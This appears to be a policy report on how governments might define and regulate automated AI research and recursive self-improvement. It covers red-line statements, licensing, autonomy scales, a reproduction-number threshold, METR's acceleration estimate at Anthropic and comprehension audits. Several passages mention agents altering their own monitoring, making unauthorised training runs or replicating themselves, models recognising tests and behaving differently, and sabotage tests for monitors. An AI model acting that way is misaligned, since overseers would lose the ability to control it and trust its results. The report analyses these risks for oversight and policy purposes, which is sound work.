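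AISI is supposed to supply more detail in new international standards. The government promised to publish these before the G20 summit in Miami in December, but had not done so when Downing Street issued its statement on 1 December. To turn Burnham's principle into a usable threshold, the standards would have to define control, perhaps by setting how quickly staff must be able to stop an agent or how much of its work they must be able to explain. They would also have to specify whether the rules apply to models that a company uses only internally.

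Even good standards may not bind anyone. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, but Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. The G20 also includes the United States, where Trump opposes binding rules. At home, Burnham has only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent tests. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that companies are unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a condition would give AISI more leverage, though a company that did its research in California could still keep its most advanced internal models out of Britain.

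The British government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require data centres and other essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These reports could reveal an attack by a research agent, but the bill isn't meant to monitor how companies do AI research.

### The 2024 Beijing statement

The principle that people should approve any self-improvement by AI is older than the British proposals. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a set of red lines at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Under one red line, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...".

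The statement applies this rule to the creation of new systems with similar or greater abilities, as well as to a system that changes itself. It therefore covers a team of models that designs a separate successor, which Khanna's description of AI that "can train itself" might miss. The statement also requires both approval and assistance, so a manager's sign-off would not be enough if AI had designed and trained the successor from start to finish.

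However, the statement doesn't specify how much assistance a person must give, and its wording mixes capability with permission. "Should be able to" suggests that a model breaches the rule if it could improve itself unaided, even if its owner never lets it try, while "without approval" suggests that the breach depends on what the owner has allowed. Testing the model could enforce only the first reading.

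The scientists wanted developers to have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Those levels would have determined who had to register, but not when a model was contributing too much to research.

A later appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Its examples included a ban on systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The word "significantly" excludes trivial changes, such as a program adjusting one of its own settings. But the example drops the requirement for human assistance, so a company could more easily comply just by signing a form.

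Clymer and colleagues took up the problem of approval in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). They pointed out that the criteria for meaningful approval were unclear, and proposed four safeguards for developers whose agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

- staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its systems, even as agents take over the work;
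- the company should be able to detect and prevent serious misuse of its computers by agents, such as unauthorised training runs;
- it should quickly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research;
- it should protect its research agents well enough to stop both insiders and outsiders from stealing them.

These safeguards are much more specific than the Beijing statement about what a responsible company would do. The requirement to understand training is especially useful because people can't meaningfully approve a change they don't understand, and an outside auditor could check that understanding by questioning the staff. But "significantly automate or accelerate" is as vague as the wording in the Sanders–Casar bill. This matters less here because a company that applied the safeguards too early would mainly waste some money, while one that misread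 the Sanders–Casar clause could be prosecuted.

### Which arrangements count as a loop

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has a project to find practical thresholds for recursive self-improvement and to plan what developers and governments should do when a system reaches them. Under the definition in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, an AI system must be able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in a way that makes it meaningfully more capable, and the improved version must then make further improvements.

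The requirement for a second round is useful because it distinguishes a loop from an isolated gain. If an agent makes a training program 20 per cent faster and engineers use the result for an unrelated model, the gain is isolated. It becomes part of a loop if the faster program trains a better version of the agent, which then finds another improvement. A regulator could look for loops in a company's records by tracing which model produced each improvement and where the company used it.

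The institute expects recursive self-improvement to come from gains that build up across the models, their tools, the software that divides work among agents, and the connections between those agents, rather than from a single breakthrough. A threshold based only on tests of new models would therefore miss part of the process. For example, a company might keep the same model for six months but give it better tools and let it run in teams, so that it completes projects it could not finish before.

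Jackson, who works on the initiative, asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Three hypothetical uses of the same model show why the configuration matters. In the first, the model suggests code and an engineer decides whether to use it. In the second, agents test training methods on small models overnight, on computers not connected to the company's main systems. In the third, agents edit the code that trains the company's next frontier model, and the company upgrades the agents each week using their findings.

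The overnight agents may do more of the research without human help than the agents in the last case, but their work can't affect the main systems until someone moves it there. In the last case, a mistake can enter the next model and influence later work before anyone examines it. A sensible rule would therefore depend on whether an improvement can return to the agents that made it, how long that takes, whether the agents can alter their own monitoring, and how much computing power they can use without approval.

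The institute acknowledges that there is still no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Each of these responses may need a different signal. For example, evidence that a company's agents have begun to improve themselves could justify closer monitoring even if the gains were small, but it would be weak grounds for a pause.

RAND, an American research organisation, published the taxonomy *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* in October 2026. Keeping these two subjects apart, as AISI does, would help legislators, who could require companies to report on automated research as it grows and reserve stricter rules for a self-improvement loop that runs with little human involvement. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, says that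 now is the time to prepare.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak" from "strong" recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into its own production, as when people use iron tools to mine and work iron. (Yampolskiy uses "weak" self-improvement to mean that a system improves within a fixed method.) The essay supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but warns that fear of uncontrolled self-improvement could lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, harming medical research, economic growth and national security.

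Someone at a leading developer accepts a legal requirement for human control "in actual fact" and not just in name, so the dispute with supporters of a broad ban is partly over scope. A rule about practical control would not restrict coding assistants, but the research clause in the Sanders–Casar bill might. However, a company's employees have an interest in a narrow rule. Such a rule would also do little to slow AI progress, and the speed of that progress worries many people even when researchers remain in charge.

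### Two scales for AI agents

Two academic scales describe in more detail what people do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, University of Washington, 2025) defines five levels by the role of an agent's user. The examples in the table apply these roles to an AI research project.

| Level | User's role | Example in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A researcher plans the experiment and asks the agent to write particular pieces of code |
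| 2 | Collaborator | The researcher and the agent plan together, divide the work and can take over each other's tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the researcher for advice, such as which models to compare |
| 4 | Approver | The agent runs the project and asks only for permission to take certain steps, such as using more computing power |
| 5 | Observer | The agent runs the project, and the researcher can watch the logs and stop it |

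The step from consultant (level 3) to approver (level 4) is probably the most important one for a law on research. A consultant can still change the direction of the project, while an approver mostly answers requests that the agent has framed and may never learn about the options the agent rejected. A statute that required "human approval" would therefore permit level 4, but one that required people to choose the research questions would normally limit agents to level 3 or below.

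Like Zheng and colleagues, Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy from its capability. They suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, based on its capabilities and operating environment. A regulator could enforce this limit, because a company that ran an agent above its certified level would be in breach even if nothing went wrong.

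They also propose a way to test how much help an agent needs. Evaluators would gradually vary the user's involvement to find the least that still lets the agent pass. For example, an agent might complete 40 per cent of a set of research projects alone, 60 per cent if it could ask for permissions, and 85 per cent if a researcher advised it on direction. If the pass mark were 80 per cent, the agent would need the researcher as a consultant. This could help apply AISI's definition, since the test measures whether the agent needs human intervention, not merely whether a human intervenes.

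Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, by contrast, is closer to the levels of driving automation. It has six grades of autonomy, from none at A.0 to full autonomy at A.5, based on how far the agent can act without a person's direction. Autonomy is one of four properties in their profile of an agent, along with efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals, and generality (the range of tasks it can perform).

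The additional properties help because autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. A program that adjusts one training setting all night could get a high grade for autonomy but low grades for goal complexity and generality. An agent that designs new training methods, writes the code and can launch large runs would get high grades for all four properties. A regulator could set a threshold on a combination, such as high autonomy and high efficacy, to exclude the simple program. But a company could then dispute four grades instead of one.

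Both scales work best for a single agent and the people responsible for it. In a large research programme, one agent may plan a project, a hundred others may carry it out, and another may check the results. Each of the hundred might have an active "approver", but the approver could be an AI system. A law that used either scale would have to reserve the user's role for people, and would probably have to grade the whole programme as well as the individual agents.

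### Licences and limits on risky research

Some groups would require companies to get permission before they reach a dangerous level of automation. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has proposed a British regulator with the power to license frontier developers. The regulator would supervise models before, during and after development and prohibit certain capabilities, including "unauthorised replication" and "autonomous self-improvement".

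Under ControlAI's wording, a company could presumably make replication lawful by obtaining authorisation, but self-improvement would still be autonomous even with permission. The proposal therefore resembles a licensing system for most frontier work combined with a ban on autonomous self-improvement. Because ControlAI lists autonomous self-improvement as a capability, the ban would rest on a capability threshold.

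*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, proposes three tiers of licences for training a frontier model, operating large computing facilities, and building applications that substantially extend a licensed model's abilities. The licences would apply to models above certain compute thresholds. The facility licence could help regulators detect a large automated research programme even if no single training run was big enough to need a licence. The application licence might cover a company that turned an approved model into a team of research agents. But either licence could miss a smaller programme that used its computing power efficiently.

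A licensing scheme published in China in July 2026 has five tiers. More tiers can let a regulator increase duties gradually, so a company that moves slightly over a boundary doesn't face a sudden jump in cost. But five tiers also require the regulator to define four boundaries and defend them against companies that would prefer the lower tier. Each boundary needs a test that still works as the technology changes.

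The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes instead that once AI research reaches a threshold, resources should move away from the riskiest research. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its research computing power on agents that look for better training methods and 10 per cent on monitoring and security. When it crosses the threshold, it might have to cut the agents' share to 30 per cent and use the freed computing power for safety work. Researchers could continue with most projects, so a false alarm would do much less harm than under a ban. Regulators might then be willing to set the threshold earlier.

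The weak point of such a plan is deciding what counts as safety research. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model could make safety experiments cheaper, but it could also make the next frontier model stronger, and a company would have a reason to call it safety research. Outside reviewers would need to check at least the largest projects, with enough expertise to recognise when a project's stated purpose is misleading. Anthropic moved technical employees into safety and security work, which shows that a company can shift its resources, though Anthropic chose the amount and timing itself.

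People inside the AI industry have also supported managing automated research, including the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July. Chan, Clark, Pachocki, Hinton and others wrote a September 2026 paper on the subject. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist at its rival OpenAI, and Hinton, one of the field's best-known critics, has spent years warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Their involvement makes it harder to dismiss concern about automated research as coming only from outsiders, but agreeing on a numerical threshold is much harder than agreeing that the pace needs to be managed.

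### A reproduction number above one

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* offers a candidate for such a number: its reproduction number for research gains, with the threshold at 1.

In a simplified example, AI adds 10 units of improvement to a company's models in the first cycle. The improved models would add 15 units in the second cycle if the remaining problems were no harder. But each unit now takes 25 per cent more effort, so they add only 12 (15 divided by 1.25). The reproduction number is 12 divided by 10, or 1.2. If it stays at 1.2, the third cycle adds 14.4 units and the tenth adds about 52.

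If each unit instead takes twice as much effort, the second cycle adds only 7.5 units, and the reproduction number is 0.75. The next two cycles add about 5.6 and 4.2 units. The gains keep shrinking, and their total never exceeds 40 units.

This threshold is attractive because it marks a real change in behaviour. The gains from a given improvement eventually die out at 0.9 but not at 1.1. A doubling of speed, as in Anthropic's test, is a reasonable warning sign, but nothing special has to change between 1.9 and two.

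Loops just below and just above the threshold of 1 look almost the same at first. With a reproduction number of 0.95, three cycles add about 28.5 units in total. With 1.05, they add about 31.5. Ordinary uncertainty in benchmark scores could hide that difference. After ten cycles the totals are about 80 and 126, which are much easier to tell apart, but by then a regulator may have missed the chance to act. A cautious regulator would therefore need a trigger well below 1, perhaps 0.8, and would have to accept that some loops that set it off would have faded without intervention.

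The reproduction number also does not measure how long a cycle takes. At 1.2, the tenth cycle begins nine years after the first if each cycle lasts a year, and nine months after it if each lasts a month. Yudkowsky made the same point about neutrons with his example of the Chicago reactor. A usable rule would have to combine the reproduction number with a measure of time, such as how long AI's contribution takes to double.

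A faster pace does not by itself establish that the number is above 1, either. Marketplace reports that AI could account for about 80 per cent of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Next year AI might add another 1.0, which would suggest a growing loop, or only 0.3, which would suggest a fading one. Some sceptics cited by Hyperdimensional point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If more of the acceleration comes from that spending, AI's contribution is smaller than it seems.

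*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, examines a related quantity, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. It assumes that AI does all research on AI software and that the supply of chips stays the same. If the number is more than one, better software adds enough research effort to make the next doubling come sooner. Eth and Davidson find a value above one plausible, but the evidence comes from past research by people, who may run out of ideas or computing power at a different rate from AI.

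Physical limits could also bring a reproduction number back below 1. Agents that find better ideas still need chips and electricity to test them, and a company can't double its power supply in a week. Regulators could therefore slow a loop by capping electricity or computing power, even if nobody had measured the loop precisely. A cap would also slow useful research, so a government would need fairly good evidence before imposing one.

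### Doubts about a red line

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers whose views Semafor reported. They worked at leading companies and universities, and were split over whether regulators should set red lines for automated research. Some doubted that any concrete line could correspond to the danger.

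That doubt is reasonable because a threshold based on a benchmark can miss a dangerous model that scores badly and catch a harmless one that scores well. The share of work that AI performs is also an unreliable measure, since the most important decisions may be a tiny part of the total. The participants expected AI to move gradually from assistant to autonomous developer, which would give a regulator no obvious place to set the threshold. This also seems to be why the Institute for Security and Technology has found no agreed trigger.

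Supporters of a red line can reply that the law often divides a gradual scale. A fixed alcohol limit for drivers is easier to enforce than a duty to be sober enough, even though drivers don't become dangerous at exactly that reading. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the Los Angeles Times that progress speeds up as AI does more of the work, because AI is much faster than people. If so, waiting until everyone agrees that AI has taken over would leave little time to respond, and a less accurate line that applied earlier could be better.

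The alcohol comparison is imperfect because nobody has data on automated AI research like the decades of crash data that connect a driver's breath-alcohol reading to the risk of a crash. John Thickstun of Cornell told the same newspaper that earlier attempts to have AI models train and improve other AI systems brought minor gains and no big creative leaps, although Aguirre thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. A threshold based on those earlier attempts could easily have been set in the wrong place.

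Academics were also more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. Company researchers have seen more of the internal evidence, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join a company. The interviews had only 25 participants, so they are better evidence of which arguments experts find persuasive than of how common each view is. They also took place before progress sped up in 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

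Almost all of the 25 participants favoured measures based on transparency. Transparency is easier to support than a red line because it doesn't require agreement on where danger begins, and the information could later help officials choose a threshold. But 17 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, a duty to publish information only about released models would leave out the systems that matter most for automated research.

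## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency, but that does not settle which figures a company should disclose. It could report how much of its research AI carries out, how fast its models are improving, how well they do on tests, or whether its staff still understand the work. These figures can support different conclusions about the same company, and most of those now public come from the companies themselves.

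### Anthropic's index of AI-led work

The simplest measure of delegation is AI's share of new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all put this share at 75 per cent or more. The figure is fairly easy to produce, but it does not distinguish code that an engineer specified line by line from code that an agent decided to write.

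Anthropic grades its research work by how staff and AI divide it, using an automation scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At the "AI collaborates" level, AI shares the work with a person. At "AI leads", which Anthropic also labels AL4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. According to Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work in August was at "AI collaborates" or higher.

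Suppose a researcher asks Claude to compare three ways of ordering training data. Claude writes the code, launches the runs and drafts the results, while she reads the graphs and asks for one run to be repeated. This task counts as AI-led. If she had designed the experiment herself, asked Claude for parts of the code and interpreted the results, it would probably count as collaboration. In both cases she chose the question, so the share of AI-led work could rise substantially while people still set the direction of the research.

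The share also depends on how the company weights its tasks. If Claude leads 26 tasks that each take an hour, and people lead 74 that each take ten hours, Claude leads 26 per cent of the tasks but only about 3 per cent of the hours. A regulator comparing two companies would need both to use the same weights.

Anthropic says it used its own models to rate the work. Models can grade far more tasks than people can, but they can judge only from the records they see, which may leave out decisions researchers made in conversation. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, since reporting that AI does a high share of the work might impress investors but worry regulators. A regulator could check the result by drawing its own random sample of tasks and having two qualified people grade each one without seeing the model's rating. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would not give officials the access needed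 for this check.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that if the trend continues, Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible. The rise since February is steep, but staff probably handed over the easiest tasks first, so the remaining ones may take longer to automate.

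### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built its "automated research intern", defined as a system that can complete well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. The definition includes both a capability and a limit on the system's role, because people still set the research priorities.

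OpenAI has also published figures on its staff's productivity, the speed of experiments and how much individual researchers use coding agents. The amount of agent work per researcher is a useful sign of how thinly each researcher's attention is spread. It is a weaker sign of delegation, because a researcher who runs ten agents at once might discard most of what they produce.

OpenAI's most useful figure for a regulator may be how often people had to intervene, broken down by estimated task length, because AISI's test is whether human intervention is needed. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

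A falling intervention rate could mean that the agents need less help or that their supervisors have stopped checking their work. Bodkin and colleagues add that an intervention doesn't prove that a researcher understands the work, since they can tell an agent to try again after seeing only that the result was bad. They also point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which any of these figures would trigger a limit.

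### Why delegation and acceleration differ

Claude's 26 per cent share would not by itself speed up research a great deal. If AI reduced 26 hours of a 100-hour project to zero and the other 74 hours stayed the same, the project would run 100 ÷ 74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because someone still has to supervise the tasks that AI leads.

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that nobody has accelerated limits the speed of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of Claude's code became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

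A company can still double its speed while AI leads only 26 per cent of the work, provided AI also helps with the rest. In the same example, the remaining 74 hours of work would have to be done in 50, or about 1.5 times as fast. This is plausible at Anthropic, where AI at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work. The 26 per cent figure therefore does not show whether speed has doubled.

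A company could also delegate all its staff work to AI and still fall far below a twofold acceleration threshold. Suppose a project needs 20 days of staff work and then 80 days of computer time. If AI did all the staff work instantly, the project would still take 80 days, so it would run only 1.25 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

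METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Its staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal test scores, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficiently the company trains its models. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

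The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It based its finding that the models made about two years' worth of gains in one year on this estimate.

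Including unreleased models changed the result considerably. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. A regulator who could test only released models would therefore have noticed less of the acceleration.

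The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Overall, most of the METR staff on the project believe that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. They limit this conclusion to "well-specified tasks", since the index mostly covers work that is easy to check. METR warns that it may have overestimated the acceleration for this reason, or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. METR also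 warns that it may have underestimated the acceleration, because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data or new ideas that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

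### The redacted evidence

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to achieve it.

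That is a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator, who could be bound to secrecy like the officials who review new medicines. Thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and suggests that the subpoena ask for the full report. Even the full report might not settle the matter, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

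### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures of AI capability. The acceleration seemed to come from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering and improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A better training method can therefore speed up progress whether people or AI systems invented it.

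METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the report, Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of it, but other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure.

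One can use the 80 per cent figure to estimate how much AI itself speeds up progress, but the estimate depends on how one divides the credit. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, with AI responsible for 0.8 of the extra unit.

| Question | Calculation | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| How fast would the company be if only AI's contribution were added to its old pace? | 1 + 0.8 | 1.8 times |
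| What is AI's share if the causes multiply each other? | 2^0.8 | about 1.74 times |
| How much faster is the company now than it would be without AI? | 2 ÷ (2 − 0.8) | about 1.67 times |

METR's reported wording doesn't make clear which of these it meant. All three central estimates are below two, so on these figures a law that applied only when AI *by itself* doubled the pace of progress would not yet cover Anthropic. The same figures can meet Anthropic's own threshold, because that threshold depends on the overall pace.

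The uncertainty in METR's estimate affects the result much more than the choice of formula does. If Anthropic's overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.2 under every formula. If the pace had tripled, AI would have multiplied it by about 2.1 to 2.6, depending on the formula, and even the stricter law would apply.

Anthropic has had the same difficulty judging its own position. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of its August risk report was just below two. Brinsa writes that the company considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said it "seems plausible" that the true figure was above two.

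A statute with an acceleration threshold should specify how certain the measurement has to be. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so a rule that required 95 per cent confidence that the pace had at least doubled would not apply, but a rule that covered any company unable to rule out a doubling would apply. The first rule makes sense for a ban, and the second for a duty to report or to admit an outside evaluator.

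### Why productivity is hard to measure

Another way to estimate acceleration is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because staff put little effort into answering and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

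METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report for the number of people surveyed, its framing and its coarse questions. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported smaller but still large gains. They believed AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about earlier research on how badly people judge their own speed.

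In that research, METR measured how long open-source developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. In a later study (METR, 2026), tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for developers returning from the first study, and 4 per cent less for new recruits. The confidence intervals for both later estimates include zero. METR thinks that AI probably did speed up the work by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger than these estimates, because some of the developers and tasks that benefited most had dropped out of the comparison. For instance, developers who rely heavily on AI may avoid submitting tasks that they might have to do without it.

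This problem gets worse as people depend more on AI, because a laboratory where everyone uses agents all day has no one working without them to serve as a comparison. A regulator could ask a company to give a few randomly chosen teams an older model for a month, which would show how much the newest one adds. The company probably wouldn't volunteer, because it would lose some output.

Output statistics need no comparison group but require strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The gain is smaller if agents write long-winded code, or code that engineers soon replace. Kwa (2026) stresses that this is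 his own opinion and that colleagues disagree.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

Tests of a model's ability are easier to repeat than any of these measures, and an outside evaluator can run them. Their main weakness is that passing a test may not mean the model can do useful work. SWE-bench Verified, for example, asks models to fix real software problems and checks the results automatically. A March 2026 study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Research tasks are often harder to check than software fixes, so a high score on the checkable ones may overstate what a model can contribute.

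METR's "time horizon" is meant to put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. Evaluators first measure how long each task takes a human expert, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The original tasks ranged from one-second steps in software development to research engineering problems designed for an eight-hour day. The evaluators then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, not that it can work for five hours.

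A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025 that the model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If a law set its threshold at "can complete tasks that take a skilled person four hours" without giving a success rate, it would be unclear whether that model had crossed it.

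Even an 80 per cent success rate is low for unsupervised research. If a project has ten steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success, and nobody corrects mistakes, all ten will succeed only about 11 per cent of the time. Agents that notice and repair their own errors can do much better, so the horizon for single tasks doesn't directly predict how well a model will handle a long project.

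The test can no longer measure newer models reliably. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The test therefore can't show whether a model has reached a threshold set at a month of research work. Adding month-long tasks would be slow and expensive, because evaluators would need to pay experts to complete each one to establish how long it takes.

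METR has also looked for evidence outside private laboratories. It studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and classified improvements by whether people or agents made them. This approach measures real advances, and anyone can check who made them. But the contest has a clear goal and gives quick feedback, which makes it better suited to agents than open-ended research is.

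Models can also recognise some tests. A November 2026 study in METR's notes covered 19 tests of alignment, which look at how a model chooses to behave, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the test environment looked fake. A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised might behave differently as a research agent, so evaluators also need to observe it while it does research.

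### Testing whether staff understand the work

None of these measures shows whether the people who approve AI's research understand it. Anthropic's definition of "AI leads" requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research, much like a doctoral thesis defense.

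Suppose AI agents run several hundred experiments, and a team adopts the resulting recipe for training the company's next model. The auditors choose this recipe and study the code, the results and the records of who decided what. They notify the team only after that, so it has too little time to learn what it should already have known. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the auditors could ask why the team chose this mix of data, how the method fails and what changed after the early runs. Team members may use AI to find and display documents, but not to analyse the work or compose answers.

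Someone on the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how the research proceeded. The team must also be familiar with the main findings and have analysed the results carefully. Nobody has to explain what inside a trained network makes it behave as it does, because researchers in general can't yet do that. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone can answer questions about each important aspect. The team must have had this understanding when it approved the work.

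The auditors then issue a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team corrects the problem. After repeated fails, a department can lose its authority to release systems and have to withdraw earlier ones. The team can appeal, and individuals should not face discipline, since fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

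A company can discover a widespread problem by auditing a random sample of its projects. If a fraction *p* of the projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding one. When only 5 per cent would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance, so the auditors would do better to look for warning signs, such as large changes with little human review.

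This proposal gives some substance to a legal requirement for "human approval", because it tests whether the approver could have had a good reason to approve the work. It also sets a clear condition for stopping, which the companies' published figures do not. But much depends on the auditors, who need months of access to the company and about as much expertise as the staff they question. An audit also can't measure the speed of research, since a team could understand everything it did and still help double the pace of progress.

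The evidence so far supports the concern behind the audits more than the audits themselves. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower still for automated accounts. Fewer comments could partly mean that the code had fewer faults. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding errors.

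Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on such evidence of understanding, so nobody appears to have tried comprehension audits at a large laboratory. A trial could run alongside "oversight red-teaming", proposed by Chan and colleagues in 2026, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage an experiment and checks whether the company's monitoring detects the attempt. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting embedded outside evaluators, who could conduct the first audits if the companies gave them access to the research teams as well as the models.

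## One research programme judged under each definition

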